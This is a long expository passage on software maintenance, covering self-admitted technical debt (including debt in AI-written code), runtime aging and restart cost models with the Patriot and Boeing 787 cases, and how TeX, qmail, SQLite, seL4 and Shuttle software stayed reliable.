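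A list of patterns is easy to apply, but it misses admissions in other words and flags some innocent comments. When Gabriele Bavota and Barbara Russo checked a sample of flagged comments, more than 25 percent were false positives. Later researchers trained classifiers instead. Everton Maldonado and others labeled 62,566 comments by hand and trained a program to learn which words distinguish admissions from ordinary comments. Huang and others combined the votes of several classifiers. They compared the methods by F1 score, which is

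F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of flagged comments that are real admissions and R is the share of real admissions that the method flags. The patterns scored 0.123, Maldonado's classifier 0.576 and the combined one 0.737.

Bavota and Russo's check suggests that three quarters of the comments that the patterns flag are real admissions. If so, an F1 of 0.123 would mean that the patterns find only about 7 percent of all admissions. The estimate is rough because it combines results from different projects, but it suggests that studies based on the patterns cover only a small part of the debt that developers admit, mostly the part they admit in unusually blunt terms.

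Maldonado and Shihab found that developers admitted to shortcuts in 2,457 of 33,093 comments from five projects, and sorted these admissions into five types. Design debt ("really should be a separate class") made up 42 to 84 percent, depending on the project. Requirement debt, or unfinished code, made up 5 to 45 percent. Defect debt ("Bug in the above method"), test debt and documentation debt together made up less than 10 percent. The comment about the charities would count as design debt.

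These counts also depend on how willing developers are to admit debt. Wilson (2023), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, notes that "FIXME" appears 18 times in a small open-source project he contributes to and about as often in the much larger code base at his job. He suggests that this may be because he is less comfortable with debt at work, or may be a coincidence. The counts would look the same if his colleagues had just as much debt but admitted less of it.

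### Measuring how long a comment lasts

Researchers measure persistence by tracing a comment that acknowledges a shortcut from the commit that added it to the commit that removed it. Many comments are still in the code when the study ends. Statisticians call these observations censored, because only the comment's minimum lifetime is known. Leaving them out makes debt look shorter-lived than it is.

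Suppose the shop's programmers added nine such comments on the same day. They removed five, after 10, 20, 30, 60 and 400 days, and the other four are still there after 1,000 days. The five removed comments had a median lifetime of 30 days. But the median for all nine is 400 days, because the fifth was removed then. It will stay 400 days however long the other four last, since they have already outlasted the rest.

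In practice, programmers add comments on different days. Suppose the shop has three more comments that are 50 days old and still in place. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each comment only for as long as someone has observed it. After 30 days, nine of the 12 comments remain, or 75 percent. The three new ones leave the calculation at 50 days, so it continues with six. One of these disappears on day 60, which lowers the estimated share still in place to 75 × 5/6 = 62.5 percent. Another disappears on day 400, which lowers it to 62.5 × 4/5 = 50 percent. The estimated median is again 400 days.

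### Four studies of removal

In 2016, Bavota and Russo repeated Potdar and Shihab's work, this time on 159 projects. In 2017, Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues traced comments through the histories of five Java projects in *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018) used the same data in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?* to find out what happened to the code when a comment disappeared.

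| Study | Projects | Comments removed | Time before removal | Removed by the person who added them | Removals in which the code around the comment changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potdar and Shihab | 4 | 26.3–63.5% | – | – | – |
| Bavota and Russo | 159 | 57% | over 1,000 commits on average | 63% | – |
| Maldonado and colleagues | 5 | 40.5–90.6% | median of 18–172 days | 54.5% on average | – |
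| Zampetti and colleagues | the same 5 | 31–85% | – | – | 33–63% |

The studies measured time differently. A thousand commits might take a few weeks in a busy project and years in a quiet one. A few very old comments also raise the averages above the medians. *FIXME* (2022), the source for Potdar and Shihab's removal figures, also gives a second range for Maldonado's data, 82 to 613 days. It labels these times as medians and the shorter ones as averages, but the original study's abstract gives the shorter times as the medians.

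Both studies measured the lifetimes of removed comments only, the same mistake as in the first calculation for the shop. In Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, developers had removed only 31 percent of the comments. A median lifetime for Hadoop's removed comments therefore describes less than a third of the total, and most of the others had no removal date.

Removal rates also depend on how researchers clean the data. The last row of the table starts from the 3,727 comments left after Zampetti and colleagues discarded duplicates and inconsistent records. The lowest rate in the cleaned data is 31 percent, compared with 40.5 percent in Maldonado and colleagues' results. The method for finding comments matters too, since Bavota and Russo used the patterns and Maldonado and colleagues used a classifier. But removal rates varied widely even among the five projects in a single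 study, so much of the difference probably comes from the projects themselves.

In both studies that measured who removed comments, it was usually the person who had added them. Maldonado and colleagues also found that comments lasted longer when somebody else removed them. Naur would expect this, because the author of a shortcut knows what it was for. A simpler explanation is that people remove most of their own comments while they are still working on a feature, so the comments left for others have already lasted a while.

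### What happened to the code

A comment can disappear without anyone fixing the problem it describes. Zampetti and colleagues examined 1,983 apparent removals of comments attached to a particular method (a function in Java). In 292 of them, someone had only renamed the file, moved the comment or reworded it, which left 1,691 real removals. In 44 percent of these, the whole method or the class containing it disappeared along with the comment. In 10 percent, developers deleted the comment and left the method as it was. In the remaining 46 percent, or 779 cases, they removed the comment and changed the method in the same commit.

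Some of those 779 changes were clearly repairs. According to a comment in the web server Tomcat, a parameter should be set only if it was still empty, and the developer who removed the comment added that check. But in 339 cases more than half of the method changed, so the comment may have disappeared in a rewrite with another purpose. Developers noted in the commit message that the debt had been dealt with, or did not need to be, for only about 8 percent of all the removals.

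Deleting code can be the right repair, as when a comment marks a temporary workaround for removal before release. If a comment is deleted but the code stays the same, the comment may have been wrong. In Gerrit, a code review tool, a developer deleted a comment about the need for a better way to sort some records, explaining that the existing order was reasonable.

In all, 779 of the 3,727 comments, or 21 percent, disappeared along with a change to the method they were attached to. The true share may be somewhat higher, because this part of the study left out 260 removed comments about whole classes or files. The estimate is still much lower than the removal rates in the table, so those rates are poor evidence that developers usually fix the shortcuts they acknowledge. However, deleting the code spares the program's owner the extra maintenance work caused by the shortcut, just as repairing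 it would.

It is unclear how much harm admitted debt does while it stays in the code. *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) reports that the few earlier studies found no concrete evidence of harm to quality or maintenance. In one of them, by Wehaibi and others, files with admitted debt had more bug fixes in some projects and fewer in others. According to Sierra and colleagues, the same study found that changes involving admitted debt were harder to make but less likely to introduce defects. Miyake and others found that even ordinary comments are associated with more bug fixes later. Developers may simply comment more on difficult code, in which case the shortcut may not have caused the difficulty.

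### Admissions about AI-written code

Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, searched public Python and JavaScript projects for comments that mention AI-written code. Using the keywords TODO, FIXME, HACK and XXX, they found 81 that also admitted debt among 6,540 different comments from November 2022 to July 2025. In 34 of the 81, the developer was unsure whether the AI's code was right or complete. In 22, the developer blamed the AI for a problem, and in 19 the AI had helped with existing debt, for example by writing tests. The other six were unclear.

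One developer wrote, "Copilot suggested this function (I have no clue what the regex is doing)". A regex is a compact pattern for matching text. The developer was admitting to what Storey calls cognitive debt, which was probably present from the moment they accepted the suggestion.

Test debt made up 21 percent of the 81 comments, compared with 2 percent in Maldonado's earlier data. Al Mujahid and Imran suggest that developers let AI write the code and put off checking it. However, they counted any request to verify AI-written code as test debt, while the older definition covered missing or inadequate tests. The sample also consists of people who chose to mention the AI, and one obvious reason to mention it is to warn others that nobody has checked the code. The study didn't follow the comments over time, so it can't show whether anyone checked the code later.

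Coding agents also write such comments. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Brahmi and others of 525 comments in which agents had recorded debt. It summarizes the combined findings of that study and Al Mujahid and Imran's as postponed testing, incomplete adaptation, and concerns about requirements and design. It would be useful to know how long the agents' comments last. Human developers often return to their own notes, but an agent that starts each session without its earlier conversation will act on a note only if it opens the right file or someone points it there.

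### Tool-detected issues in AI-authored commits

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, March 2026) is a much larger study that covers problems whether or not developers had acknowledged them. The researchers collected about 302,600 commits from 6,299 public GitHub repositories. Each commit carried an explicit sign, such as a co-author line, that one of five AI assistants had written it or helped to write it. The researchers ran static analysis tools on the code before and after each commit and attributed an issue to the commit if it appeared only afterward, on a line that the commit had changed.

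Of the 484,366 issues found, 89.3 percent were code smells, which don't break code but make it harder to maintain. The most common was error handling so broad that it can hide unexpected failures. Another 6.0 percent were correctness issues, mostly names that the code used but didn't define, and 4.7 percent were security issues, such as unsafe handling of file paths. Only 9.1 percent of commits introduced any issue, but those that did introduced 17.5 on average. Together, the commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

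The researchers then looked for each issue in the latest revision of its repository. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364, or 22.7 percent, were still there. The other 77.3 percent counted as resolved, either because someone had fixed the issue or because someone had deleted or completely rewritten the file. In a manual check of 99 issues, 14 percent were false alarms, and the method was wrong about whether the issue had survived in 15 percent.

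More than half of the tracked issues were less than three months old, so 22.7 percent is not a long-term survival rate. Splitting them by age gives a better picture:

| Time since the issue appeared | Issues | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of issues that remain hardly changes with age, which suggests that most issues disappear within weeks and the rest tend to stay. If issues kept disappearing at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest ones should remain. *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items* (2020) found something similar before AI assistants were common. In open-source systems, tool-detected issues that lasted beyond 100 days could remain for a very long time. The interpretation of the newer study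 is uncertain, however, because its age groups contain different commits, and the assistants and the projects that used them changed over the period.

Comparing the 22.7 percent with the removal rates for admitted debt does not show that developers clean up after AI more thoroughly than after themselves. Many tool-detected issues are as small as an unused variable, which a programmer can delete in seconds, while a developer who writes a TODO usually has more work in mind. Liu and colleagues also had no human-written commits for comparison because, they explain, developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so there is no reliable way to identify commits that people wrote alone.

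## How running software degrades and why restarting helps

Unlike structural aging, runtime aging degrades a program even when nobody changes its code, as with the shop's slow server. Parnas compared it to kidney failure and said that a process like dialysis can clear out the waste.

### From a missing line to a full memory

A fault is a mistake in the code, such as a missing instruction to release memory after a price quotation. Each time that code runs, it leaves a small error in the program's internal state, say 2 kilobytes that the program still occupies but no longer needs. The errors add up until they cause a failure that customers notice. If the shop issues 100,000 quotations a day, it loses 200 megabytes a day, and 4.2 gigabytes of free memory run out in three weeks. A programmer who tests the same code with 1,000 quotations loses only 2 megabytes and has no reason to suspect a fault.

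Trivedi and Vaidyanathan's *Software Rejuvenation* lists other errors that build up in this way. A process may lock a file and never unlock it, so other processes wait indefinitely. Fragmentation splits free space into pieces too small to use, so a request for 10 megabytes can fail with 500 megabytes free. Rounding errors accumulate in repeated arithmetic. Some aging faults act every time the code runs, while others need a rare coincidence, such as two customers canceling at the same instant, which makes them very hard to reproduce. A restart helps with both kinds because the program starts with fresh memory, no locks and its counters at zero.

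### A missile battery's clock and an aircraft's counter

On February 25, 1991, a Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict where a Scud would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, which amounts to multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, and the computer could keep only 24 bits. Each tick therefore came out about 0.0000000954 seconds short. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

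3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.343 s

After first detecting a missile, the radar looked for it only in a small area around the predicted position. The clock error shifted that area:

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error | Shift of the search area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

According to GAO, the system would lose track of a Scud after running for about 20 hours. GAO's distances correspond to a missile flying at about 2,000 meters per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 meters, which is still far too large for the system to track the missile.

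The designers expected a mobile battery to run for a few hours at one location, and the fault mattered little in that use. In the Gulf War, the Army kept batteries running in fixed positions. Israeli data revealed the drift two weeks before the attack. Army officials released corrected software on February 16, but it reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. They also warned users about very long run times, without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero, so a restart every few hours would have kept the error small.

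The Boeing 787 had a fault that gave no such gradual warning. According to a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directive in the Federal Register (2015), the units that control the plane's generators contain a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into failsafe mode. If all four main units were switched on at the same time, they would enter this mode together, and the plane would lose all alternating-current power, even in flight. Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing.

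The directive doesn't give the counter's size, but 248 days fits a common design. A signed 32-bit counter overflows when it reaches 2³¹, and if it adds one every hundredth of a second, that takes

2³¹ ÷ 100 = 21,474,836 seconds ≈ 248.6 days

The FAA required airlines to power down each plane at least every 120 days, less than half the limit. Watching for slow responses or rising memory use would not have helped, because a counter can work normally until it overflows. Having four units gave no protection either, since all four had the same counter.

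### Restart at once, or never

A restart interrupts service, so an operator has to decide how often to do it. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed deliberately stopping a program, preferably when it is least busy, and immediately restarting it in a clean state, which they call rejuvenation. Their model has four states. A freshly started program is robust. After a while it becomes failure-probable, meaning it still works but may fail. Then either it fails and needs repair, or the operator rejuvenates it first. After a repair or rejuvenation, it is robust again.

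They assumed that the time spent in each state follows an exponential distribution. This means that the chance of leaving a state in the next hour is the same however long the program has been in it. Let λ be the failure rate in the failure-probable state and r the rate at which the operator restarts the program from there. The program then stays in that state for 1/(λ + r) hours on average, and a share λ/(λ + r) of these stays end in failure. Suppose a failure costs F dollars and takes f hours to repair, a restart costs R dollars and takes s hours, and the program stays robust for m hours on average. One full cycle costs

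(λF + rR)/(λ + r)

dollars and lasts

m + (1 + λf + rs)/(λ + r)

hours. The long-run cost per hour is the first divided by the second:

C(r) = (λF + rR) / [m(λ + r) + 1 + λf + rs]

This has the form (A + Br)/(D + Er), and its slope is (BD − AE)/(D + Er)². The sign of the slope doesn't depend on r, so the cost either falls steadily or rises steadily as restarts become more frequent. The operator only has to compare the two extremes. Restarting the moment the program becomes failure-probable costs R/(m + s) per hour, and never restarting costs F/(m + 1/λ + f) per hour.

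The result follows from the exponential assumption, under which a program degraded for a month is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one degraded for a minute. If a restart is ever worthwhile, it is therefore worthwhile as soon as the program degrades. The assumption describes leaks poorly. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves that the failure rate settles at a constant when there are no leaks and rises as leaks accumulate.

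In *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi extended the model to failure rates that change over time. If the rate starts low and keeps rising, a short wait adds little risk of failure and postpones the cost of a restart, while a long wait makes an expensive failure likely. A single delay in between can then be best, although with some costs it is still best to restart at once or never.

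One of their numerical examples shows the difference, if we read its units as hours and dollars. On average, a program stays robust for 240 hours and would then take another 480 hours to fail. Repairing a failure takes 0.6 hours at $5,000 an hour, or $3,000, and a restart takes 0.3 hours at $500 an hour, or $150. In the last column below, the failure rate is proportional to the time spent in the failure-probable state.

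| Restart after entering the failure-probable state | Cost per hour, constant failure rate | Cost per hour, rising failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| At once | $0.62 | $0.62 |
| After 30 hours | $1.20 | $0.59 |
| After 100 hours | $2.07 | $0.72 |
| Never | $4.16 | $4.16 |

About 6 percent of programs fail within the first 30 hours if the rate is constant, compared with 0.3 percent if it rises from zero. With a rising rate, the best delay before restarting is 30.2 hours, but this saves only 6 percent compared with restarting at once, so the exact delay matters much less than restarting at all.

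The figures in both columns depend on the operator knowing when the program becomes failure-probable, which is often unrealistic. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan describe a later model, by Garg and others, in which the operator can't see this and restarts the program at fixed intervals. With the numbers above and a constant failure rate in the failure-probable state, the best interval is about six days from one start to the next, at a cost of $2.42 an hour. A best interval exists even with exponential times because a fresh program must degrade before it can fail, so its risk of failure rises from zero after each start. Restarting at the right moment would cost only $0.62 an hour, nearly four times less, so in this example a reliable sign of degradation would save far more than a better schedule.

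Operators also rarely know how the failure rate changes. Dohi and colleagues developed a way to estimate the best delay directly from past failure times, but in their simulation the estimate kept fluctuating until they had about 50 failures. Collecting that many might be acceptable for a web server whose crashes do little harm, but not for a missile battery.

### Aging in servers and in language-model serving

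Measuring resource use can give a warning before anything fails. *Modeling and Analysis of Software Aging and Rejuvenation*, by Trivedi, Vaidyanathan and Goševa-Popstojanova, describes how researchers at Duke University regularly collected data on resource use from nine Unix workstations and used it to estimate the time to exhaustion. The simplest estimate divides the amount of a resource that remains by the rate of loss, so a server with 3 gigabytes free that loses 200 megabytes a day has 15 days left. Later estimates also took the workload into account. The Apache web server uses a simpler method, killing and recreating its processes after they have served a certain number of requests.

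The programs that run language models are newer and handle requests of very unequal size. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (Cotroneo and Cukic, 2026) ran the same 7-billion-parameter model for 36 hours in each of six setups. Four used vLLM, a widely used serving program, with either its older V0 engine or its newer V1 engine, and either alone or inside Triton, Nvidia's more general server. The other two used a basic server that handles one request at a time. The study tracked the memory private to each serving process and used a trend test that allows for the strong similarity between successive readings.

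| Setup | Memory growth per hour | Time to fill 1 GB at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM V1 alone | 1.8 KB | 63 years |
| vLLM V1 in Triton | 5.9 KB | 19 years |
| vLLM V0 alone | 13 KB | 9 years |
| Basic server, overloaded | 31 KB | 3.7 years |
| Basic server, light load | 103 KB | 1.1 years |
| vLLM V0 in Triton | 157 KB | 9 months |

Memory use grew in every setup, but users would hardly have noticed. The clearest slowdown was in vLLM V1 alone, where the median response time rose by about 2 percent over the 36 hours, though output per second also rose slightly. GPU memory use showed no significant trend. Since every setup ran the same model, Cotroneo and Cukic attribute the differences to the ordinary software around the model.

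These rates are too low to worry most operators, who would probably restart the server to install an update long before memory ran out. The rates are also uncertain, because each setup ran only once. The basic server's memory grew faster under light load, which the researchers take as a sign that growth depends more on elapsed time than on the number of requests, but with only one run at each load, the difference could be chance. The vLLM setups also used three versions of the program, so the older engine may not be the only reason for the faster growth. In vLLM V1 alone, memory rose during the first few hours and then leveled off, which looks more like warming up than like a leak. The growth in V0 inside Triton is more suspicious, because it came in jumps of several megabytes that the process never fully released.

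In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) ran four programs written by language models under long workloads. Memory use rose in all four, and response times fluctuated or got longer in several. All four programs were AI-generated, so the result doesn't show whether they age faster than programs people write.

### What a restart leaves in place

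A restart, unlike retraining a model, loads the same code and weights as before. Dohi and colleagues point out that the fault remains in the software, so errors start to build up again immediately. A restart also clears only the program's memory. If the shop's server has saved a wrong price to the database, it will read that price again after the restart.

Routine restarts can also hide a fault that is getting worse. Suppose the shop restarts its server every night, and a careless patch increases the leak from 200 megabytes a day to 2 gigabytes. The server has 4.2 gigabytes free each morning, so nobody notices. In December the number of quotations triples and the server loses 6 gigabytes a day. It runs out of memory after about 17 hours, months after the patch, and the programmer who wrote the patch may have forgotten it or left. If the shop had recorded memory use just before each restart,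 someone could have seen the increase the day after the patch.

The FAA treated the power-downs on the 787 as an interim measure while Boeing developed a repair. *FAA's Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes (2018)* gave airlines 12 months to install new software in the generator control units. Until they installed it, airlines had to keep switching the planes off in time to avoid losing electrical power. Afterward they could stop. The installation takes five hours of labor, which the FAA priced at $425, and each power-down takes one hour, or $85. The installation therefore costs as much as five power-downs, or about 20 months of them, although some planes also needed other updates that took up to 16 more hours.

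## How some long-lived software stayed small and reliable

Restarts and repairs deal with faults that are already in a program. The maintainers of a few widely used programs also changed how they worked so that fewer faults would get into the code or stay there. Their methods vary widely, and not all of their programs stayed small.

### Declaring a program finished

TeX is a program for typesetting documents, particularly mathematical ones, and its author stopped adding to it more than thirty years ago. Knuth (1990), in *The future of TEX and METAFONT*, announced that he would make no further changes except to correct extremely serious bugs. He accepted that any complex system can be improved but thought an unchanging one had great value, and he wanted TeX to give the same results in 100 years. Each new version adds a digit of π to the version number, from 3.1 to 3.14 to 3.141. When Knuth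 dies, the number will become π, and any remaining bugs will be left unfixed.

Knuth pays a reward to the first person to find each genuine bug in TeX, and he refuses to delegate its maintenance to anyone. TeX therefore has a truck factor of one, but he has planned for this by ruling out any changes after his death. Nobody will then need what Naur called the theory of the program to judge a request for a change.

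Because of the freeze, users have to live with known shortcomings. In *The TeX Tuneup of 2008*, Knuth describes a simple change that would make one calculation round slightly better, but he calls it unthinkable because it would alter the line and page breaks in an enormous number of documents. A similar change had recently affected his own books, when the developers of MetaPost, a program for drawing figures, corrected how it calculated the size of a picture. The corrections were typically 2 points or less, under a millimeter, but they affected nearly 200 illustrations and upset the layout of more than a dozen pages.

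Knuth has also published his log of changes to TeX, *THE ERRORS OF TEX*, which has 957 numbered entries from March 1978 to January 2021. They include new features and speedups as well as bug fixes. Between version 1.0 in December 1983 and the freeze in October 1990, he made 114 entries, or about 17 a year. In the three decades after the freeze he made 46, or about 1.5 a year. This drop is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because a policy of making few changes lowers the count even if bugs remain.

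The log is better evidence of how much repair work new features cause. In September 1989, Knuth broke an earlier commitment to stability and made eleven changes, mostly to support languages other than English. Each log entry that revisits an earlier one includes its number. Of the 45 entries between October 1989 and March 1995, 18 trace back to those eleven changes, directly or through another entry. Ten of the 18 trace back to a single change, a new treatment of ligatures (joined letters such as "fi"). Most of the 18 are repairs, and a few are refinements. Knuth was a very careful programmer and had written the whole program himself, yet he was still fixing problems from that one month of additions nearly five years later.

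### Writing less code

Daniel Bernstein began writing qmail, a program that sends and receives mail on servers, in 1995, because he was sick of security holes in the dominant program, Sendmail. Bernstein (2007), in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, compares the two by counting words of code:

| Program | Early 1997 | Mid-1998 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| qmail | 117,685 | 124,540 | 6% |
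| Sendmail | 209,955 | 232,188 | 11% |

The 1998 version of qmail was still current when its author, Daniel J. Bernstein, wrote about it in 2007. He knew of four bugs in the 1.0 releases, whereas Sendmail's release notes reported hundreds in the versions he compared. Sendmail was less than twice as large, so size explains little of the difference. If "hundreds" means only 200, Sendmail had about one known bug per 1,200 words of code and qmail one per 31,000. Sendmail's greater popularity may explain some of this gap, since more users find more bugs.

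Bernstein kept qmail smaller by letting the operating system do work that Sendmail did itself. Users of either program can leave instructions for handling their mail, such as forwarding it or running another program. Sendmail had its own code to check whether a user was allowed to read the instruction file and to track which user had written the instructions, and that code had contained quite a few bugs. qmail starts a small delivery program under the user's own account, and the operating system then enforces its usual permissions. This requires an extra process for each delivery, which Bernstein considered a minor drawback.

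Bernstein also tried to make bugs less likely in the code he did write. Large parts of qmail run as separate processes that can't reach each other's variables. One early bug shows why this helps. A function stored a message's date in a variable shared by the whole program, and did nothing if the variable already held a date. This worked in a program that sent one message and then stopped. When Bernstein reused the function in a program that sent many, each later message would have carried the date of an earlier one.

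A third way to reduce security holes is to limit the amount of trusted code, meaning code whose bugs could let an attacker violate the user's security requirements. Suppose a program that decodes pictures can only read one picture and write out the decoded version. An attacker who takes control of it with a malicious picture can only change the decoded picture, which they could have done anyway by sending a different one. Bernstein admits that he isolated none of qmail's code this way, so a bug anywhere in it could have been a security hole. He attributes qmail's security to its having few bugs.

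In 1997 Daniel J. Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in his mail server, qmail, and by 2007 nobody had found one that he accepted. The closest was a counter that could overflow, which he considered harmless because standard configurations limited the memory available to qmail. Because that protection came from outside qmail, the program could become unsafe without any change to its code if the machines running it changed. In 2020, researchers at the security company Qualys used an overflow from that period to take control of default installations.

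### Testing every branch

SQLite, a database library that programmers build into other programs, has grown throughout its life. SQLite's *Documentation Source Text* gives an early count of 62,210 lines. The count was 77,600 at version 3.7.8, according to SQLite, and 155,800 at version 3.42.0 in 2023. Neamtiu and colleagues found rising total complexity in nine programs, including SQLite. SQLite's maintainers claim that it stayed reliable while it grew.

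SQLite's developers attribute much of its reliability to testing. They report 92 million lines of test code and scripts, 590 times as much as the library itself. The ratio is this high mainly because about 90.5 million of those lines, by their earlier count, are test scripts for queries that they run on SQLite and four other databases to check that the answers agree. The remaining tests are still about ten times the size of the library.

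SQLite's tests take every branch in its core in both directions. To check that the tests would detect an error, a script disables branches one at a time and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass, either they are inadequate or the branch does nothing useful and can be removed. The developers don't consider a bug fixed until they have added a test that would have revealed it. Before each release, they go through a checklist of about 200 items by hand.

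As the pricing function showed, tests can cover every branch without combining two exceptions. SQLite had a similar problem. From 2014, new tools called fuzzers generated huge numbers of strange inputs and kept those that made the program behave in a new way. They found many problems in code that already had full branch coverage, including crashes and a few wrong answers. The developers now spend most of their testing time on fuzzing. They have also found that fuzzing conflicts with the goal of full branch coverage. Checks for things that should never happen protect against malicious input, but a full coverage requirement discourages programmers from adding them because no test can trigger them.

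SQLite's developers say they couldn't have added many recent features without full test coverage, which gives them confidence that a change in one place has no unintended effects elsewhere. They also call it laborious and "probably not cost effective for a typical application". They have had less success with the kind of static analysis used to estimate technical debt. Their attempts to remove compiler warnings have introduced more bugs than static analysis has found.

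### Proving that code meets its specification

A mathematical proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, which tests can only sample. seL4 is a microkernel, a minimal operating system core that leaves most other functions to separate programs. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The researchers proved that 7,500 lines of the C code always behave as a formal specification requires. They didn't verify the assembly code or the code that starts the system.

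For the shop's pricing function, such a proof would cover every combination of exceptions. But someone would first have to specify whether the coupon applies before or after the $20 minimum. If the specification had the wrong order, the proof would only confirm that the code had the same wrong order.

The computer-checked proof of seL4 is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. Design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years, including the time spent developing new methods and tools. Some later proofs took much less work. The researchers needed only 7.4 person-months to prove that programs on seL4 can't change each other's data or gain new powers without permission. They could reason about the specification because the earlier proof guaranteed that the code followed it.

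A change to verified code can invalidate part of the proof, which someone then has to repair. The developers have kept the proofs up to date since 2009, mostly to account for new features, simplifications and faster code. They find it hard to predict how much work a repair will take, and they expect people who want additional verified features to help pay for them. In most programs, someone who adds a special case leaves much of the resulting work to later maintainers. A proof requires developers to do more of that work before release, which gives them a strong reason to keep features out.

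### Asking how a fault got through

The Space Shuttle's flight software was large and kept changing. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) puts it at about 420,000 lines, with another 1.4 million for building, testing and simulation. IBM, and later Loral, changed it over 15 years to support new payloads, landing sites, engine controls and computers. About 275 people worked on it, or one for every 1,500 lines of flight code. After each delivery, NASA spent six to nine months testing the software and training crews before using it in flight.

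When the Shuttle team found a fault, they removed it, identified its root cause, corrected the weakness in their process that had kept it from being caught earlier, and searched the rest of the software for similar faults. In the shop, a programmer who learns that the coupon pushes small orders below the minimum would usually just swap the two rules. The Shuttle team would also have asked why nobody had tested a small order with a coupon, added such cases to the standard tests, and checked whether any other discount came after the minimum.

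Crews never had to switch to the backup system during a flight. This is a good record but a coarse measure, and the National Research Council gives no defect counts. All four main computers ran identical software, so a single fault could have affected all of them, as with the Boeing 787's generator controls. One serious fault appeared about 20 minutes before the scheduled first launch in 1981, according to an account that the NASA Office of Logic Design reproduces in part. The backup could not be initialized properly alongside the main software, and NASA had to delay the flight. Even though no crew needed the backup, the software evidently contained errors at some point that could have killed a crew. Orr (2015), who worked on the software, describes how the team recorded when each of these errors entered it and when someone found it.

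The process also depended on keeping experienced people. NASA's *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* lists morale and an unstable workforce among the project's problems, especially from 1993 to 1998, when aerospace companies were merging.

### What other projects could copy

Some of these practices take little effort. Any team can add a test for each bug it fixes, search for similar bugs, and use facilities that the operating system already provides. A team can also isolate a picture decoder, as Bernstein suggests, without finding all the decoder's bugs.

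Full branch coverage and formal proof take far more work, and make the most sense for a small component that many others depend on. A mistake in the shop's pricing code costs the shop some money, while a mistake in SQLite or an operating system's kernel can affect millions of programs. The shop could hardly justify spending 25 person-years on its discount code, let alone employing a team the size of the Shuttle's.

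Few businesses could freeze their software as Knuth did. He didn't depend on customers' fees to pay for TeX, and he told anyone who wanted a better system to build one under another name. The shop can't leave subscriptions for someone else to build. But it could follow Parnas's advice on a small scale by keeping the interface of its pricing module fixed, so that other code only passes in an order and gets back a price.

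### The programs that nobody remembers

These programs are well known because they succeeded, so it is hard to tell whether their practices caused the success. Suppose developers had stopped adding features to 200 programs in 1990, and users had gradually abandoned 195 of them. The remaining five would all be stable and well liked, and someone who studied only those five would conclude that freezing features works. Testing this would require knowing how many frozen programs people abandoned and how many reliable programs had maintainers who followed none of these practices.

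Bortzmeyer (2010), in *Quelques pensées de Bernstein sur la sécurité*, objects that Bernstein criticized only Sendmail, which few new sites still used, and left out the rival mail programs Postfix, Exim and Courier. A comparison with Sendmail alone can't show which of Bernstein's methods mattered. If the other programs had good security records without following all of his methods, some of those methods may have been unnecessary.

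Most of these programs also had unusually stable tasks. Mail servers have to follow common standards, and a microkernel leaves most of an operating system's work to other software. Growth often happened outside the original program. Knuth expected people to improve the macro packages that prepare a document for TeX and the drivers that print the result, and most users now work through LaTeX, a large macro package with thousands of add-ons. In 2021, TeX Live, which distributes TeX with related software, reported widespread updates to packages and programs, while Knuth's fixes that year concerned obscure cases with no effect in practice. qmail 1.03 doesn't encrypt mail in transit, so sites that want encryption have to patch it or run other software alongside it.

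A person writing a thesis depends on packages as well as on TeX, so changes still affect them despite the freeze. But the freeze limits how far a bad change can spread. An error in a package for chemical formulas affects only the people who load that package, much as a faulty Linux driver affects only the people who own that device.

### Whether these cases contradict Lehman

Lehman's second law concerns programs that people keep changing, so TeX and qmail barely test it. Donald Knuth and Daniel Bernstein kept complexity down after release mainly by making few changes. In Lehman's terms, Knuth turned an E-type program into something close to an S-type one by making its existing behavior the specification. TeX fits the first law better, since people have had to keep adapting the software around it to keep it useful.

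seL4 comes closest to the exception in the second law. Its developers have continued to add features while simplifying its interfaces and repairing its proofs, which is the kind of work that Lehman said could hold complexity down. But the effort figures don't separate simplification from the rest, so they can't show how much complexity that work prevented.

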